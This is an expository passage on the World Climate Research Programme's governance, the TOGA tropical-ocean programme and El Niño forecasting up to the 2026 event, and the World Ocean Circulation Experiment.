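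Relations with the secretariat were also poor. The former director had maintained that the budget was not a matter for the committee, although under the agreement the committee prepares it. Committee members learned about the secretariat's work on cities with Future Earth, a research programme on sustainability, only after it had happened. The panel traced part of the trouble to the words "guide" and "assist" in the agreement. The chair is to guide the staff and the staff are to assist the committee, but people disagreed about how much freedom this left the director. The staff impressed the panel but were overworked.

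The panel found no evidence that the sponsors had met regularly, as the 2009 review had asked. Their directors rarely discussed the WCRP's strategy together, and some sponsors did not always attend the committee's sessions. Yet the sponsors complained that the programme paid too little attention to their aims. The committee could hardly have followed their common priorities when they seldom met to agree on any.

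### The governing board that was proposed

Slingo and colleagues recommended a governing board of no more than eight members, with overall responsibility for the WCRP. Senior representatives of the sponsors would form its core, the committee's chair and vice-chair would be automatic members, and an independent member would eventually chair it. The board would meet at least once a year, approve the high-level strategy and structure, oversee fundraising and deal with major risks. The director would report to it on staff and money. The committee would continue to lead on science and, in theory, have more time for it.

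The board's first task would have been to write a new agreement. Elena Manaenkova, then deputy head of WMO, presented both ideas to the committee on the sponsors' behalf in *World Climate Research Programme Co-sponsors' Review and Recommendations* (Manaenkova, 2018). In her slides, she described them as recommendations that still needed the sponsors' formal approval, due that June.

A year later the sponsors had apparently not acted on them. WCRP's *Report of the 40th Session of the Joint Scientific Committee* (2019) records that the ISC's representative offered to help develop new governance and suggested regular meetings between the sponsors and the committee. The chair, Detlef Stammer, strongly agreed. The first review had made much the same request ten years earlier. The committee's timetable set April 2022 as the deadline for developing a new structure and governance.

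The programme adopted a new strategy, but the board was almost certainly never set up. In January 2026 the only sponsors' agreement on WCRP's governance page was still the one from 1993. At the April 2026 session, officials from the three sponsors spoke to the committee directly, and the committee itself confirmed the budget. The record does not mention a board. The sponsors do not appear to have published a decision to reject the idea, so their reasons are unknown.

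An old agreement between such sponsors can be revised. The Global Climate Observing System, which coordinates long-term climate measurements, has the same three sponsors plus the United Nations Environment Programme. IOC's *Revised memorandum of understanding (MoU) on the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS)* (2024) describes the replacement that the system's steering committee proposed in 2024 for its 1998 agreement.

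### Independence, goodwill and unclear responsibility

The best argument for the WCRP's arrangement is that scientists and funders trust it. Slingo and colleagues found that funding agencies and intergovernmental organisations regarded the programme as independent and were comfortable taking its advice. They accepted that a single sponsor would make accountability clearer, but thought several were worth having because no one organisation could dominate and academics had a formal place alongside government services.

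Some witnesses even feared that national weather services would take over if ICSU left. The panel disagreed because many academics already took part in WMO's own weather research programme. ICSU's presence may therefore matter less for recruiting academics than for assuring them that governments do not control the agenda.

That assurance is important because the programme depends on goodwill. National funders spend billions on the scientists who take part, and those scientists choose to organise some of their work around goals they have agreed through the WCRP. About 3,000 were active in the upper-atmosphere project alone. If the sponsors began issuing orders, the scientists could stop taking part. Their unpaid time also keeps the programme cheap. In the mid-2000s, according to ICSU, the secretariat had eight staff and a budget of about 3 million dollars a year.

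Ending an activity is much harder than starting one, which is a weakness of this arrangement. The committee could probably close a core project formally by withdrawing its approval, but the project's scientists would still have their jobs, and its office might still have its own backers. GEWEX's office, for example, was to have joint support from NASA and the European Space Agency. Slingo and colleagues wanted to replace the core projects, but warned that scientists identified with the projects and that some funding agencies knew them by name. If the committee forced a project to close, the programme might lose the people involved without saving much money.

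In April 2026, members of My Climate Risk, a Lighthouse Activity that works through regional hubs, were disappointed that it might close, partly because some hubs had only just joined. Participants at the session suggested that the members write down the lessons for the rest of the programme, and left the activity's future for further discussion. The ocean project reported that it was difficult to start new work without ending some of the old.

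Some WCRP activities do end. The 2018 panel found that core projects regularly closed activities they had completed. In 2024 the committee decided to leave *10 New Insights in Climate Science*, a joint product with Future Earth, because of competing priorities, according to WCRP. But leaving a partnership is easier than disbanding a community of several thousand volunteers, and people who review their own project are more likely to end a finished task than to question whether the project should exist.

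Responsibility for larger failures is also hard to assign. When the strategy lapsed after 2015, the committee was supposed to write a new one, the secretariat to help, and the sponsors to oversee both. A governing board would have given the sponsors a scheduled meeting at which to notice the gap and one chair to pursue it. But it would have relied on senior officials from the same organisations that had not followed the earlier advice to meet, so its success was far from certain.

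## The tropical ocean programme of 1985 to 1994 and the prediction of El Niño

The El Niño of 1982–83 was the strongest of the twentieth century up to that time. Nobody had forecast it, because there were no models for forecasting El Niño, and scientists did not recognise it until it was close to its peak. *A TOGA Retrospective* (McPhaden, Busalacchi and Anderson, 2010) gives three reasons for the late detection. Few instruments in the tropical Pacific reported in real time. The Mexican volcano El Chichón erupted in March and April 1982, and its particles in the upper atmosphere made satellite readings of sea temperature too low. Scientists also expected, from six earlier events, that warm water would appear off South America around April and then spread west, but the 1982 event did not begin that way.

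The WCRP was already planning a ten-year study of the tropical oceans, and the surprise changed the plan. The National Research Council's *Learning to Predict Climate Variations Associated with El Nino* (1996), an American review of the programme, records that the planners dropped a rapid-response strategy in favour of continuous monitoring. An El Niño could develop without the usual early signs, so it made little sense to wait for them before sending out instruments.

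The Tropical Ocean–Global Atmosphere programme (TOGA) began on 1 January 1985 and ended in December 1994. It had three objectives:

- to describe the tropical oceans and the global atmosphere as one changing system, and find out how far ahead, and why, scientists could predict it;
- to study whether models that joined ocean and atmosphere could predict changes months to years ahead;
- to provide the scientific basis for a permanent observing system, if prediction proved possible.

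El Niño returns irregularly, about every 40 months on average, so an open-ended programme would have been best scientifically. According to the National Research Council, ten years was perhaps the shortest period that would cover more than one event, and the longest that American agencies and other governments were likely to approve.

### How an El Niño grows and ends

In normal conditions the trade winds blow from east to west along the equator and push warm surface water towards Indonesia. In the east, cold water rises to replace it. The boundary between the warm upper water and the cold water below, called the thermocline, is therefore deep in the west and shallow in the east.

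In the 1960s the Norwegian meteorologist Jacob Bjerknes realised that winds and sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific maintain each other. Air rises over the warm western Pacific and sinks over the cool east, and this circulation strengthens the trade winds. If the winds weaken, less cold water reaches the surface in the east, and the sea there warms. This reduces the temperature contrast between east and west, which weakens the winds further. This feedback explains how a small warming grows into an El Niño. The same feedback in reverse produces the cold conditions called La Niña. Bjerknes could not explain why the Pacific switches from one state to the other.

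The ocean's slower response explains this. In 1975 the oceanographer Klaus Wyrtki proposed that weakening winds set off a Kelvin wave, a disturbance that travels east along the equator and pushes the thermocline down. The wave would cross the Pacific in about 50 days. Water rising in the east would then be less cold, adding to the warming. By the early 1980s, researchers had confirmed that such waves travel thousands of kilometres.

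The same change in the winds also sends slower waves to the west. These Rossby waves raise the thermocline, reflect off the western edge of the ocean, and return along the equator as Kelvin waves that bring cold water closer to the surface. The weakened winds therefore warm the eastern Pacific at first and cool it some months later.

Max Suarez and Paul Schopf, and separately David Battisti and Anthony Hirst, turned this idea into a theory known as the delayed oscillator in the late 1980s. Its simplest form is one equation:

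dT/dt = aT(t) − bT(t − τ)

- T(t) is the temperature of the eastern Pacific now, in degrees above or below normal.
- dT/dt is the rate at which that temperature is changing.
- a is the strength of the immediate feedback between winds and sea.
- τ (tau) is the delay while the waves travel west and return.
- b is the strength of the delayed cooling, which depends on the temperature one delay ago, T(t − τ).

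Suppose that a is 2.2 per year, b is 3.9 per year and the delay is six months. The sea is 1.0 degree above normal, and six months ago it was 0.2 above. The rate of change is 2.2 × 1.0 − 3.9 × 0.2, or about 1.4 degrees a year, so the warming continues. Six months later the sea is 1.2 degrees above normal, but the delayed term now uses the earlier 1.0. The rate becomes 2.2 × 1.2 − 3.9 × 1.0, or about −1.3 degrees a year, so the event is ending although the sea is still warm.

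With these values a full cycle takes about three years, reasonably close to the observed average. Each swing would also be larger than the last, so fuller versions of the equation add a term that limits growth. The equation's main weakness is that its cycles are regular, whereas real events arrive two to seven years apart, partly because bursts of westerly wind lasting days or weeks can start or strengthen an El Niño and are hard to predict months ahead.

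### The first forecasts

Wyrtki and colleagues used the wave hypothesis to make the first El Niño forecast in the mid-1970s. Research ships went to look for the event off Ecuador and Peru in 1975, but it did not occur.

Mark Cane and Stephen Zebiak, at Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory, built the first model that joined ocean and atmosphere and produced a successful forecast. It was much simpler than a global climate model, because it covered only the tropical Pacific and calculated departures from a normal seasonal cycle taken from observations. The ocean part was a layer of warm water whose depth changed as waves crossed it, and the winds in the atmospheric part responded to sea temperature. To make a forecast, Cane and Zebiak drove the ocean with observed winds up to the present and then let the two parts run together.

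In 1986 they and a colleague published a forecast of an El Niño for later that year, and one developed. McPhaden and colleagues count this as the first successful prediction. The result was encouraging, but El Niño returns about every 40 months, so a forecaster who picked a year at random would be right nearly a third of the time.

A better test uses many forecasts and compares them with persistence, the assumption that the present departure from normal will continue. By the end of TOGA, the American national forecasting centre and others were issuing routine forecasts that beat persistence six to nine months ahead. Their success depended on good measurements of the ocean at the start of each forecast. For the first one to three months, the surface temperature mattered most. Beyond about a season, the models needed data on how much heat lay below the surface, because changes there usually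 come one to three seasons before changes at the surface.

### The buoy array and the western Pacific experiment

When TOGA began, scientists observed the tropical Pacific mainly with satellites, tide gauges on islands, drifting buoys and instruments on merchant ships. None of these could continuously track heat below the surface across the whole ocean. Stan Hayes, of NOAA's Pacific Marine Environmental Laboratory in Seattle, proposed an array of moored buoys, which became the Tropical Atmosphere Ocean (TAO) array.

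Earlier moorings on the equator had carried expensive current meters. The new design left these out, so NOAA could afford many more moorings. Each one measured the wind, the sea surface temperature and the water temperature at several depths down to 500 metres, and sent the readings ashore by satellite. The array grew through the decade to nearly 70 moorings, and the last was deployed in December 1994, the final month of the programme.

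Anyone could use the array's data within hours or days, whereas oceanographers had typically kept new measurements to themselves for years while they prepared publications. Forecasters could not have used the array without this rapid access, because they needed data on current ocean conditions to predict those of the next season.

Satellites observed the ocean between the buoys, but TOGA had little control over the satellite missions. NASA and the French space agency launched TOPEX/Poseidon, which measured the height of the sea surface, in time for the programme's last years. A NASA instrument for measuring winds was due in 1989, near TOGA's midpoint, but construction delays postponed its launch until 1996. The spacecraft carrying it failed the following June, as a very strong El Niño was developing.

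TOGA's largest field study was the Coupled Ocean Atmosphere Research Experiment (COARE), whose intensive phase ran from November 1992 to February 1993. Hundreds of scientists from more than 20 nations went to the western Pacific, where the ocean surface is warmest. GARP's planners had originally chosen this region for GATE. COARE put more emphasis on measuring the ocean and atmosphere together, to find out how much heat, water and momentum pass between them, especially during westerly wind bursts.

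As with clouds, models use approximate formulas for these exchanges, based on quantities such as wind speed and the temperature difference between sea and air. The COARE scientists aimed to measure the heat entering the ocean to within about 10 watts per square metre, since a larger error could hide whether the warm water was gaining or losing heat. Their measurements led to better formulas, which researchers still use, and improved how models represent tropical clouds. The benefit for El Niño forecasts is harder to isolate, because forecasters were improving their models in several ways at once.

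### What the WCRP did and what national agencies paid for

The WCRP provided the international plan. A steering group under the British oceanographer Adrian Gill set the scientific scope, and the WCRP supported a project office to coordinate the work. WMO and the IOC sponsored a board, under Antonio Moura of Brazil, which collected governments' commitments of ships, instruments and money.

National agencies funded and carried out the rest of the work. NOAA, the National Science Foundation and NASA were the main American funders, and NOAA designed the moorings. France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also supported the array. The French overseas research agency, ORSTOM, organised measurements from merchant ships out of New Caledonia. Japanese, French, Australian and Chinese research ships worked alongside American ones in COARE.

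Much of the Pacific work would probably have happened without the WCRP. NOAA had been studying the equatorial Pacific since 1979. When the international steering group formed in 1983, a National Research Council committee was already writing its own plan for El Niño research, which it later described as growing from the efforts of relatively few scientists with ordinary funding.

TOGA's plan covered all three tropical oceans, but the United States concentrated on the Pacific because El Niño affects North America. When the programme ended, scientists had studied the Indian and Atlantic oceans much less thoroughly than the Pacific and had fewer instruments there. Even when the WCRP included an ocean in its plan, how well scientists observed it depended largely on who would fund the work.

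Coordination probably made more difference to data sharing and to COARE, which needed many countries to work in one place at the same time. It also brought into one programme meteorologists and oceanographers who had mostly worked apart. McPhaden and colleagues credit TOGA's research directly with the start of routine seasonal forecasting at the main weather centres. They worked in the field themselves and were writing for the IOC's fiftieth anniversary, so they had reason to be generous, but the centres did adopt the methods.

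After 1994 the WCRP continued this research through CLIVAR, which also succeeded the programme's parallel ocean survey. The array needed a permanent owner, which was difficult to find.

### The mixed record of 1997–98

The El Niño of 1997–98 was by some measures even stronger than that of 1982–83, but this time scientists followed it day by day. The buoys recorded the bursts of westerly wind, and buoys and satellites showed the Kelvin waves crossing the Pacific.

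Once the event was under way, forecasters used it to predict seasonal weather elsewhere. In mid-December 1997 NOAA's Climate Prediction Center forecast January-to-March rainfall over the United States with record accuracy for the centre. Forecasters also expected extreme drought in India, Australia and South Africa, but rainfall there was near normal, possibly because of unusual conditions in the Indian Ocean.

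Predictions of the El Niño itself were much less impressive. Models had little skill at predicting its very rapid start or its sudden end one or two seasons ahead. The Cane–Zebiak model, which had been so successful in 1986, missed the onset.

Christopher Landsea and John Knaff compared twelve models with a simple statistical scheme in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting the Very Strong 1997–98 El Niño?* (2000). The scheme used only the usual seasonal pattern, the current temperatures and their recent trend, and contained no physics of the ocean or atmosphere. For forecasts up to eight months ahead, none of the models had a smaller overall error than the scheme. Some predicted the start or the end of the El Niño better than the scheme, but none did so for both at six to eight months. At six to eleven months, neither the models nor the scheme predicted even half of the peak warming.

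This is a more demanding test than comparison with persistence, which a model can beat by reproducing the usual fading of El Niños in spring, but it covers only one unusual event. Physics-based models improved steadily over a longer period. McPhaden and colleagues estimate that between the mid-1990s and 2010 these models gained one to two months of extra warning for the same skill.

### Why forecasts made before spring are less reliable

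El Niño forecasts lose much of their skill when they span the northern spring. The trade winds and the temperature contrast along the equator are usually weak then, so a small disturbance can determine whether a warming grows or fades. A forecast for December avoids this period if it is made in July rather than February.

Ludescher, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026* that El Niño can usually be predicted reliably only about six months ahead. (ENSO, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, covers El Niño, La Niña and the related swings in air pressure.) Forecasts made in spring often turn out to be false alarms, even when more than three-quarters of model runs agree.

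Machine-learning researchers have tried to extend this limit by training networks on past temperatures and other records, then testing them on years left out of the training. *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) describes a network whose forecasts had a correlation above 0.5 with observed temperatures up to 16 months ahead. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in timing, and 0 no relation. The network did better than the average of a group of physics-based models beyond nine months, and better than a group of statistical models beyond six. For forecasts of June temperatures that start before spring, it had useful skill ten months ahead, compared with six for a simpler network.

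Other networks have not overcome the problem. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts*, found that skill still declined in spring, and suspected that their network lacked some of the ocean and atmospheric measurements it needed. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that produces a range of possible outcomes, which widens in February, just before spring. A forecaster could use the width of the range to judge how far to trust the forecast, even if the forecast were no more accurate.

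### Forecasting the record El Niño of 2026

The 2026 event developed from a cool Pacific. Surface temperatures were below average along most of the equator until February, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026). In January, NOAA nevertheless put the chance of an El Niño by August to October at 61 per cent.

Ludescher and colleagues were more doubtful. Their first method measures how closely air temperatures in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific vary with those in the surrounding region, because these links usually strengthen in the year before an El Niño. The method had been right in 13 of 14 real-time forecasts since 2012. For 2026 it gave a 91.4 per cent probability of no El Niño. Their second method, which measures disorder in the temperature record, gave a 71.4 per cent probability of a weak one, with a peak of about 0.84°C. The group calculated a combined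 El Niño probability of 37.5 per cent from the few earlier cases in which the methods had disagreed in this way. The choice of data may have contributed to the error, since the first method came close to predicting an El Niño when they ran it on the records used for the second.

Most physics-based models predicted the warming but at first underestimated it. *The Strongest El Niño Ever*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026), compared their monthly runs from March to July and found that nearly every model predicted a warmer Pacific with each new run, because the ocean kept warming faster than forecast. The exception was a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose March run predicted a peak of about 4°C. Hausfather admitted that this had looked absurd at the time.

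By mid-May NOAA had raised its odds of an El Niño to 82 per cent by mid-year and 96 per cent for the following winter (Space Daily, *Forecasters say a strong El Niño is building again in the Pacific*, 2026). In early June the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, predicted the strongest event ever measured (Turner, *Coming El Niño could be the strongest ever recorded, new forecast predicts*, 2026). On 11 June NOAA declared that El Niño had begun, but it was more cautious than ECMWF about strength, giving a 63 per cent chance that the event would rank among the largest since 1950.

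In July Hausfather combined 667 runs from 14 models. The median peak was 3.6°C above normal in the central Pacific, compared with a record of 2.75°C in 2015–16, and about 91 per cent of the runs exceeded that record. Only one model, from Japan, had a median below the record. Hausfather warned that agreement among models does not show that they forecast well. The models correctly predicted warming. By 19 September the daily temperature had reached 3.07°C above normal, almost equal to the daily record from November 2015, at a time of year when strong El Niños are still growing.

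Whether the 2026 El Niño is a record depends partly on the measure. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) called it the strongest event since 1950. NOAA now uses a relative index, which subtracts the average warming across the tropics so that global warming does not make every new El Niño look stronger. On that index, the Climate Prediction Center's October *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 83 per cent chance that the average for October to December would exceed all previous events since 1950. Its *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) of 12 November put the chance at about 60 per cent.

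WMO expected the peak in December or January, so nobody could yet calculate the forecasts' final error. In October its *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) predicted an average of about 3.8°C above normal for those months. Dixon (2026), in *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño*, reported that by early December WMO was predicting 3.6°C for December to February. These figures are close to the July median, although the averaging periods and definitions of normal differ.

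The physics-based systems therefore gave at least six months' warning of an exceptional event, a clear improvement on 1997. The starting conditions may have helped, as the Pacific was close to La Niña in January 2026. EconoTimes' *Study Finds La Niña Starts Improve One-Year ENSO Forecast Skill* describes an analysis of more than 7,500 past forecasts, in which those that began during La Niña were more reliable a year ahead than those that began in neutral conditions. Machine learning is harder to judge from this event. The networks' published scores come from past years, and a network that did well on ordinary El Niños could still fail on one outside the range of its training data.

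National and European agencies ran the main forecasting systems, and WMO combined many of their results. United Nations agencies and aid organisations used the forecasts to prepare for floods and droughts, according to WMO, and some governments declared states of emergency to release extra resources.

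## The World Ocean Circulation Experiment

TOGA concentrated on the upper few hundred metres of the tropical ocean, but predicting climate decades ahead also requires knowledge of the deep ocean. The WCRP therefore planned a parallel project, the World Ocean Circulation Experiment (WOCE), to measure all the oceans from surface to bottom within a few years.

Scientists from 30 countries took the measurements between 1990 and 1997, and the analysis was to continue until 2002. The project had cost between $350 million and $500 million by August 1997, not counting the satellites, according to the WOCE International Project Office's *Ocean Circulation and Climate* (1997).

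### Why older surveys could not describe the deep ocean

In the mid-twentieth century, oceanographers assumed that the ocean's circulation was steady. According to *Achievements in Physical Oceanography*, they attributed differences between measuring stations to where the measurements were taken rather than when, so they could combine data from different decades in a single map.

Experiments in the Atlantic in the 1970s showed that the ocean is full of eddies, swirling currents typically 100 kilometres across that take about 100 days to pass a fixed point. So two ships that visit the same spot a few months apart can find different temperatures there, even if nothing has changed in the long run.

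The surveys were also sparse, especially in the southern hemisphere. Carl Wunsch, the MIT oceanographer who first proposed WOCE, recalls in an essay in *Physical Oceanography* (Jochum and Murtugudde, eds., 2006) that the two sections he and a colleague measured across the Atlantic in 1981 were the first since the 1950s.

A survey completed within a few years would provide sections from roughly the same period, although eddies would still affect the measurements. Satellites could follow the changes between cruises. The WCRP's *Scientific Plan for the World Ocean Circulation Experiment* (1986) described the result as a "snapshot" but warned that ships would measure many places only once in five or more years.

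### The two goals

The plan set two goals:

- to develop models useful for predicting climate change, and to collect the data needed to test them;
- to determine how well the WOCE data represent the ocean's long-term behaviour, and to find methods for detecting long-term changes in its circulation.

The planners based the first goal on the expectation that, by the end of the century, computers would be able to run models that resolved eddies across the whole globe. In 1986 models could barely resolve them in a single ocean basin, and the existing archive of observations was too poor to test even those models.

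WOCE, a global survey, was one of two proposals at a meeting in Miami in 1979. The other, called Cage, would have measured all the heat that entered and left the North Atlantic region through the sea and the air. A study group found Cage impractical because measurements of the atmosphere were not accurate enough, which left WOCE. Some oceanographers still wanted to send most of the ships to one basin, and a few of the most insistent withdrew when the organisers refused. The final plan combined the global survey with special studies of the Southern Ocean and of the circulation within one basin.

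### Ships, floats and satellites

WOCE relied on five main kinds of measurement:

- **Ship sections:** Research ships crossed whole ocean basins and stopped at intervals to lower a probe to the sea floor. The probe measured temperature, salinity and pressure, and bottles collected water at least every 200 metres. The plans called for about 10,000 stations on lines that ships would sail once and 18,000 on lines that they would repeat.
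- **Moorings:** Current meters on anchored lines recorded the flow of major currents for long periods.
- **Surface drifters:** Each small buoy had a large drogue underwater, so that it followed the current and not the wind, while satellites tracked it.
- **Subsurface floats:** These drifted with the deeper currents, often about a kilometre down.
- **Satellite altimeters:** Radar measured the height of the sea surface to within about 3 centimetres. The surface slopes across a current, and a steeper slope means a faster current.

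Chemists analysed the water from the bottles for substances such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that enter the sea at its surface. CFC concentrations show roughly how long ago deep water was last in contact with the air. In *The WOCE–era 3–D Pacific Ocean circulation and heat budget*, Mecking, Toole and colleagues later combined data from about 3,000 stations in the Pacific alone. The stations came from 40 cruises, and most were part of WOCE.

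The floats needed the most invention. Earlier ones communicated by sound, so oceanographers could use them only within range of an acoustic network. In 1982 Russ Davis, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and the engineer Doug Webb agreed to develop a float that would rise periodically to the surface, where satellites could locate it. To do so, it would have to change its buoyancy repeatedly on one set of batteries.

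After three years of frustration with other methods, including capsules of chemicals that produced gas, Webb turned to an electric pump. It moved oil from inside the float's rigid case into a flexible bladder outside, which increased the float's volume but not its weight, so the float rose. When the oil returned, the float sank again. The US Office of Naval Research funded the early work. The National Science Foundation then paid for ten floats in the Southern Ocean, four of which lasted two years.

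WOCE went ahead with floats that cost about 10,000 dollars each. Its survey ships released them along their routes, which saved the expense of separate cruises. Engineers soon added temperature sensors and, from 1995, suitable salinity sensors, so that a float could measure both at different depths as it rose. Argo, the permanent float network, grew out of these instruments.

### How the organisers obtained ships and money

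The international steering groups did not control enough money even for a small office in England and their members' travel. In WOCE's first newsletter (October 1985, available online from UCAR), co-chair John Woods described how the groups approached the countries and agencies that did have money.

WOCE's organisers started with the satellites. In August 1982 the WCRP's scientific committee and its oceanographic counterpart invited the heads of the space agencies to Vienna to hear what climate research needed, apparently the first such joint briefing. According to Wunsch, the organisers then used each half of the project to justify the other, telling both the space agencies and the agencies that funded oceanography that the satellites and the fieldwork had to coincide. The argument worked for the altimeter on TOPEX/Poseidon, which became the centrepiece of WOCE.

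In 1982, Wunsch drew straight lines across a map to estimate the cost of a global ship survey. The total seemed unaffordable until the organisers divided it over five years and among the institutions that could do the work. At least one oceanographer mistook the sketch for the plan and promised to ensure that nobody ever took measurements along those lines.

By October 1985 the United States, France and Germany had national WOCE committees, which could set their own goals and decide how far their country's research should overlap with the international plan. Britain hosted the project office, and Canada lent the office a director. Some scientists were already citing WOCE in grant applications, although its scientific plan had not yet appeared. They evidently expected the name to help their applications, though this does not show that it changed any funder's decision.

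Woods expected an implementation plan and an international conference in 1987, but the preparations took longer. The second volume of the WCRP's *World Ocean Circulation Experiment Implementation Plan* (1988) is dated July 1988. The conference opened at UNESCO in Paris on 28 November, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Report of the International WOCE Scientific Conference* (1989). Countries could now offer ships and instruments for specific parts of a detailed programme. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *IOC-WMO Intergovernmental WOCE Panel* (1992) records that by 1992 governments also had a joint IOC-WMO panel for the project.

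The United States was the largest contributor. According to NSF's *World Ocean Circulation Experiment*, five US agencies shared the cost: the National Science Foundation, NASA, NOAA, the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Energy.

### Shared standards and slow data

Deep water varies so little that a calibration error can look like a real change in the ocean. WOCE's *WHP Cruise Requirements*, part of the manual for the ship survey, therefore set a target accuracy of 0.002°C for temperature and 0.002 for salinity, on a scale where seawater is usually about 35. Laboratories were to check their salinity readings against bottles of standard seawater, in a room where the temperature stayed within one degree. On some repeat lines, which mainly tracked upper-ocean currents, certain measurements could have errors more than ten times as large.

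Enforcement of measurement standards was fairly weak. As late as February 1998, after the main fieldwork, WOCE had no formal system for testing laboratories with identical or blind samples. It relied on common methods, required units and independent experts who examined the ships' data afterwards. Laboratories also had their reputations to protect, since "WOCE standard" became a benchmark in oceanography.

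During the project, Clarke argued in *World Ocean Circulation Experiment* that WOCE could succeed only if oceanographers found better ways to assemble, check and distribute their data. WOCE assigned each type of measurement to a specialised data centre, usually in a laboratory that already worked with such data. For a limited time, scientists had priority in using the data they had collected, which the 1986 plan openly offered as an incentive.

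Unlike the TAO buoy data, the WOCE data set took years to complete. Its final version appeared in November 2002, about five years after the fieldwork ended. Part of this delay was reasonable, because accuracy matters more than speed when studying slow changes in the deep ocean, but it also meant that modellers, the main intended users of the data, had to wait.

### Calculating how much heat the ocean carries

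Imagine a section from coast to coast across the North Atlantic. The ocean to the north is almost closed, so if one ignores small exchanges such as rain, as much water must flow south across the line as flows north. If the northward flow is warmer, the ocean carries heat north even though no net water crosses the line:

H = k × V × (Tn − Ts)

- H is the heat transport in watts.
- k is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, about 4.1 million joules.
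- V is the volume flowing each way, in cubic metres per second.
- Tn and Ts are the average temperatures of the northward and southward flows.

If 20 million cubic metres of water flow north each second at 18°C and the same volume returns at 3°C, the northward heat transport H is 4.1 million × 20 million × 15, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts (1.2 petawatts). One petawatt was about 60 times the world's energy consumption in the 1990s.

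The calculated heat transport is meaningful only if the two flows balance, because otherwise it depends on the temperature scale. Omitting 1 million cubic metres per second of the cold flow, for example, would cause an error of about 0.01 petawatts if temperatures were in degrees Celsius but 1.1 petawatts if they were in kelvin.

V is difficult to find. Temperature and salinity give the water's density, and differences in density between neighbouring stations show how the current changes with depth, but not its speed at any given depth. An Atlantic section 6,000 kilometres wide and 5 kilometres deep has an area of 30 billion square metres. An unnoticed drift of one millimetre per second across it would therefore add 30 million cubic metres per second, more than the total northward flow in the example.

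Oceanographers used to guess a depth at which the water stood still. From the mid-1970s they replaced the guess with inverse methods, which compute speeds that fit the measurements and conserve water and salt in each region enclosed by sections and coasts. The floats were meant to help by measuring the speed directly at one depth. The wind drives an additional shallow flow, which scientists estimate separately.

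A second section further north shows how much heat the ocean loses between the two. If 0.7 petawatts cross it, the ocean between the lines must lose 0.5 petawatts to the air, assuming it is neither warming nor cooling. Over an area of 20 million square kilometres, this is 25 watts per square metre. With an independent error of 0.15 petawatts on each section, the result would be uncertain by about 10 watts per square metre. The WCRP wanted this accuracy for climate models, and the Cage group had put the existing uncertainty at about 50 watts per square metre.

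Wunsch and Alexandre Ganachaud applied inverse methods to sections around the world. They estimated that the Atlantic carries 1.27 ± 0.15 petawatts of heat northward across latitude 24° north, and that the Atlantic and Pacific together carry 1.8 ± 0.3 petawatts. Wunsch later calculated how much heat the atmosphere carries by subtracting the ocean's share from the total implied by satellite measurements of the Earth's radiation. Twenty years earlier, the best estimates had calculated the ocean's share by subtracting the atmosphere's from the total.

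The quoted errors in heat transport may be too small. Stammer, Hill and Marshall (2001) fitted a global ocean model to six years of observations. Their results agreed with earlier inverse estimates over most of the world, especially in the southern hemisphere, but their heat transport in the North Atlantic was only half as large. An error of 12 per cent, as in the estimate for 24° north, is too small to account for that difference.

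### What WOCE did not achieve

By 1997 scientists had carried out a large part of every component of the plan. They never deployed some of the open-ocean moorings, and they did little of the proposed full-depth study of the equatorial ocean. The planners had wanted a dedicated ship, the *R/V WOCE*, but used existing ships instead, and the owners lengthened several of them.

WOCE's satellite observations were also incomplete. The wind instrument that TOGA had waited for also arrived too late for most of WOCE, and no gravity-mapping satellite flew until 2002. Uneven gravity creates permanent bumps and hollows in the sea surface. Without a precise map of them, an altimeter can measure changes in a current much better than its average strength.

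The chemical measurements took ship time and money from the rest of the survey. In 1987 Bruce Warren, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, questioned whether they were worth it. The organisers dropped some of the most demanding measurements, notably argon-39, which needed more than a tonne of water per sample and a laboratory in Switzerland. They kept a large chemical programme, mainly because they doubted the survey would get funding without the chemists' support. Wunsch knew of no later study of whether the results justified the loss of coverage.

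WOCE's own results also cast doubt on how well one decade of measurements can represent the ocean. In 1992 scientists found that parts of the Atlantic at 24° north, between 1 and 2.5 kilometres down, had warmed by up to half a degree since 1957. In *100 Years of the Ocean General Circulation*, Wunsch and Ferrari consider the central advance of the past century to be the recognition that the ocean changes constantly. The WOCE data are therefore best used as a baseline for the 1990s. Ships have since extended it by repeating some of the sections, partly under CLIVAR.

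Different instruments produced separate data sets, which made the overall circulation hard to see. According to MIT's *Building the ultimate record of the ocean*, Wunsch started an effort after WOCE to combine these data sets into a single account of the changing ocean.

### How much would have happened without the WCRP

Several parts of WOCE did not depend on the WCRP. NASA had shown in 1978 that a satellite altimeter worked, and Davis and Webb began developing their float with navy money. Ocean modellers already met internationally and benefited from faster computers regardless of the WCRP, so the organisers largely left them alone.

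The global ship survey would have been much less likely without some international body. Most oceanographers study one region or process, and Wunsch recalls constant pressure to divide the project along those lines. Separate national programmes would probably have favoured the northern oceans, and their measurements would have been harder to combine. Wunsch thinks that without WOCE the heat transport calculation would have been impossible for many years, perhaps for ever. He proposed the project himself, but nobody else was organising a comparable survey.

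It is less clear that this body had to be the WCRP. The idea came from individual scientists, and the committee that met in Miami belonged to the IOC and ICSU's committee on ocean research, which might have run a survey themselves. The Soviet meteorologist G. Marchuk was also promoting a plan to have the world's research ships repeat sections in a few regions that he believed controlled the weather. Some prominent oceanographers welcomed WOCE partly because it would keep their ships out of this plan.

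The WCRP gave the survey a practical purpose, climate prediction, which probably appealed to governments more than ocean exploration would have. The Office of Naval Research, however, did not want to be associated with a public climate programme. It wanted to pay for one of the regional experiments, in the eastern North Atlantic, so the organisers kept that experiment formally separate from WOCE.

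## Handing research observing systems to permanent funding

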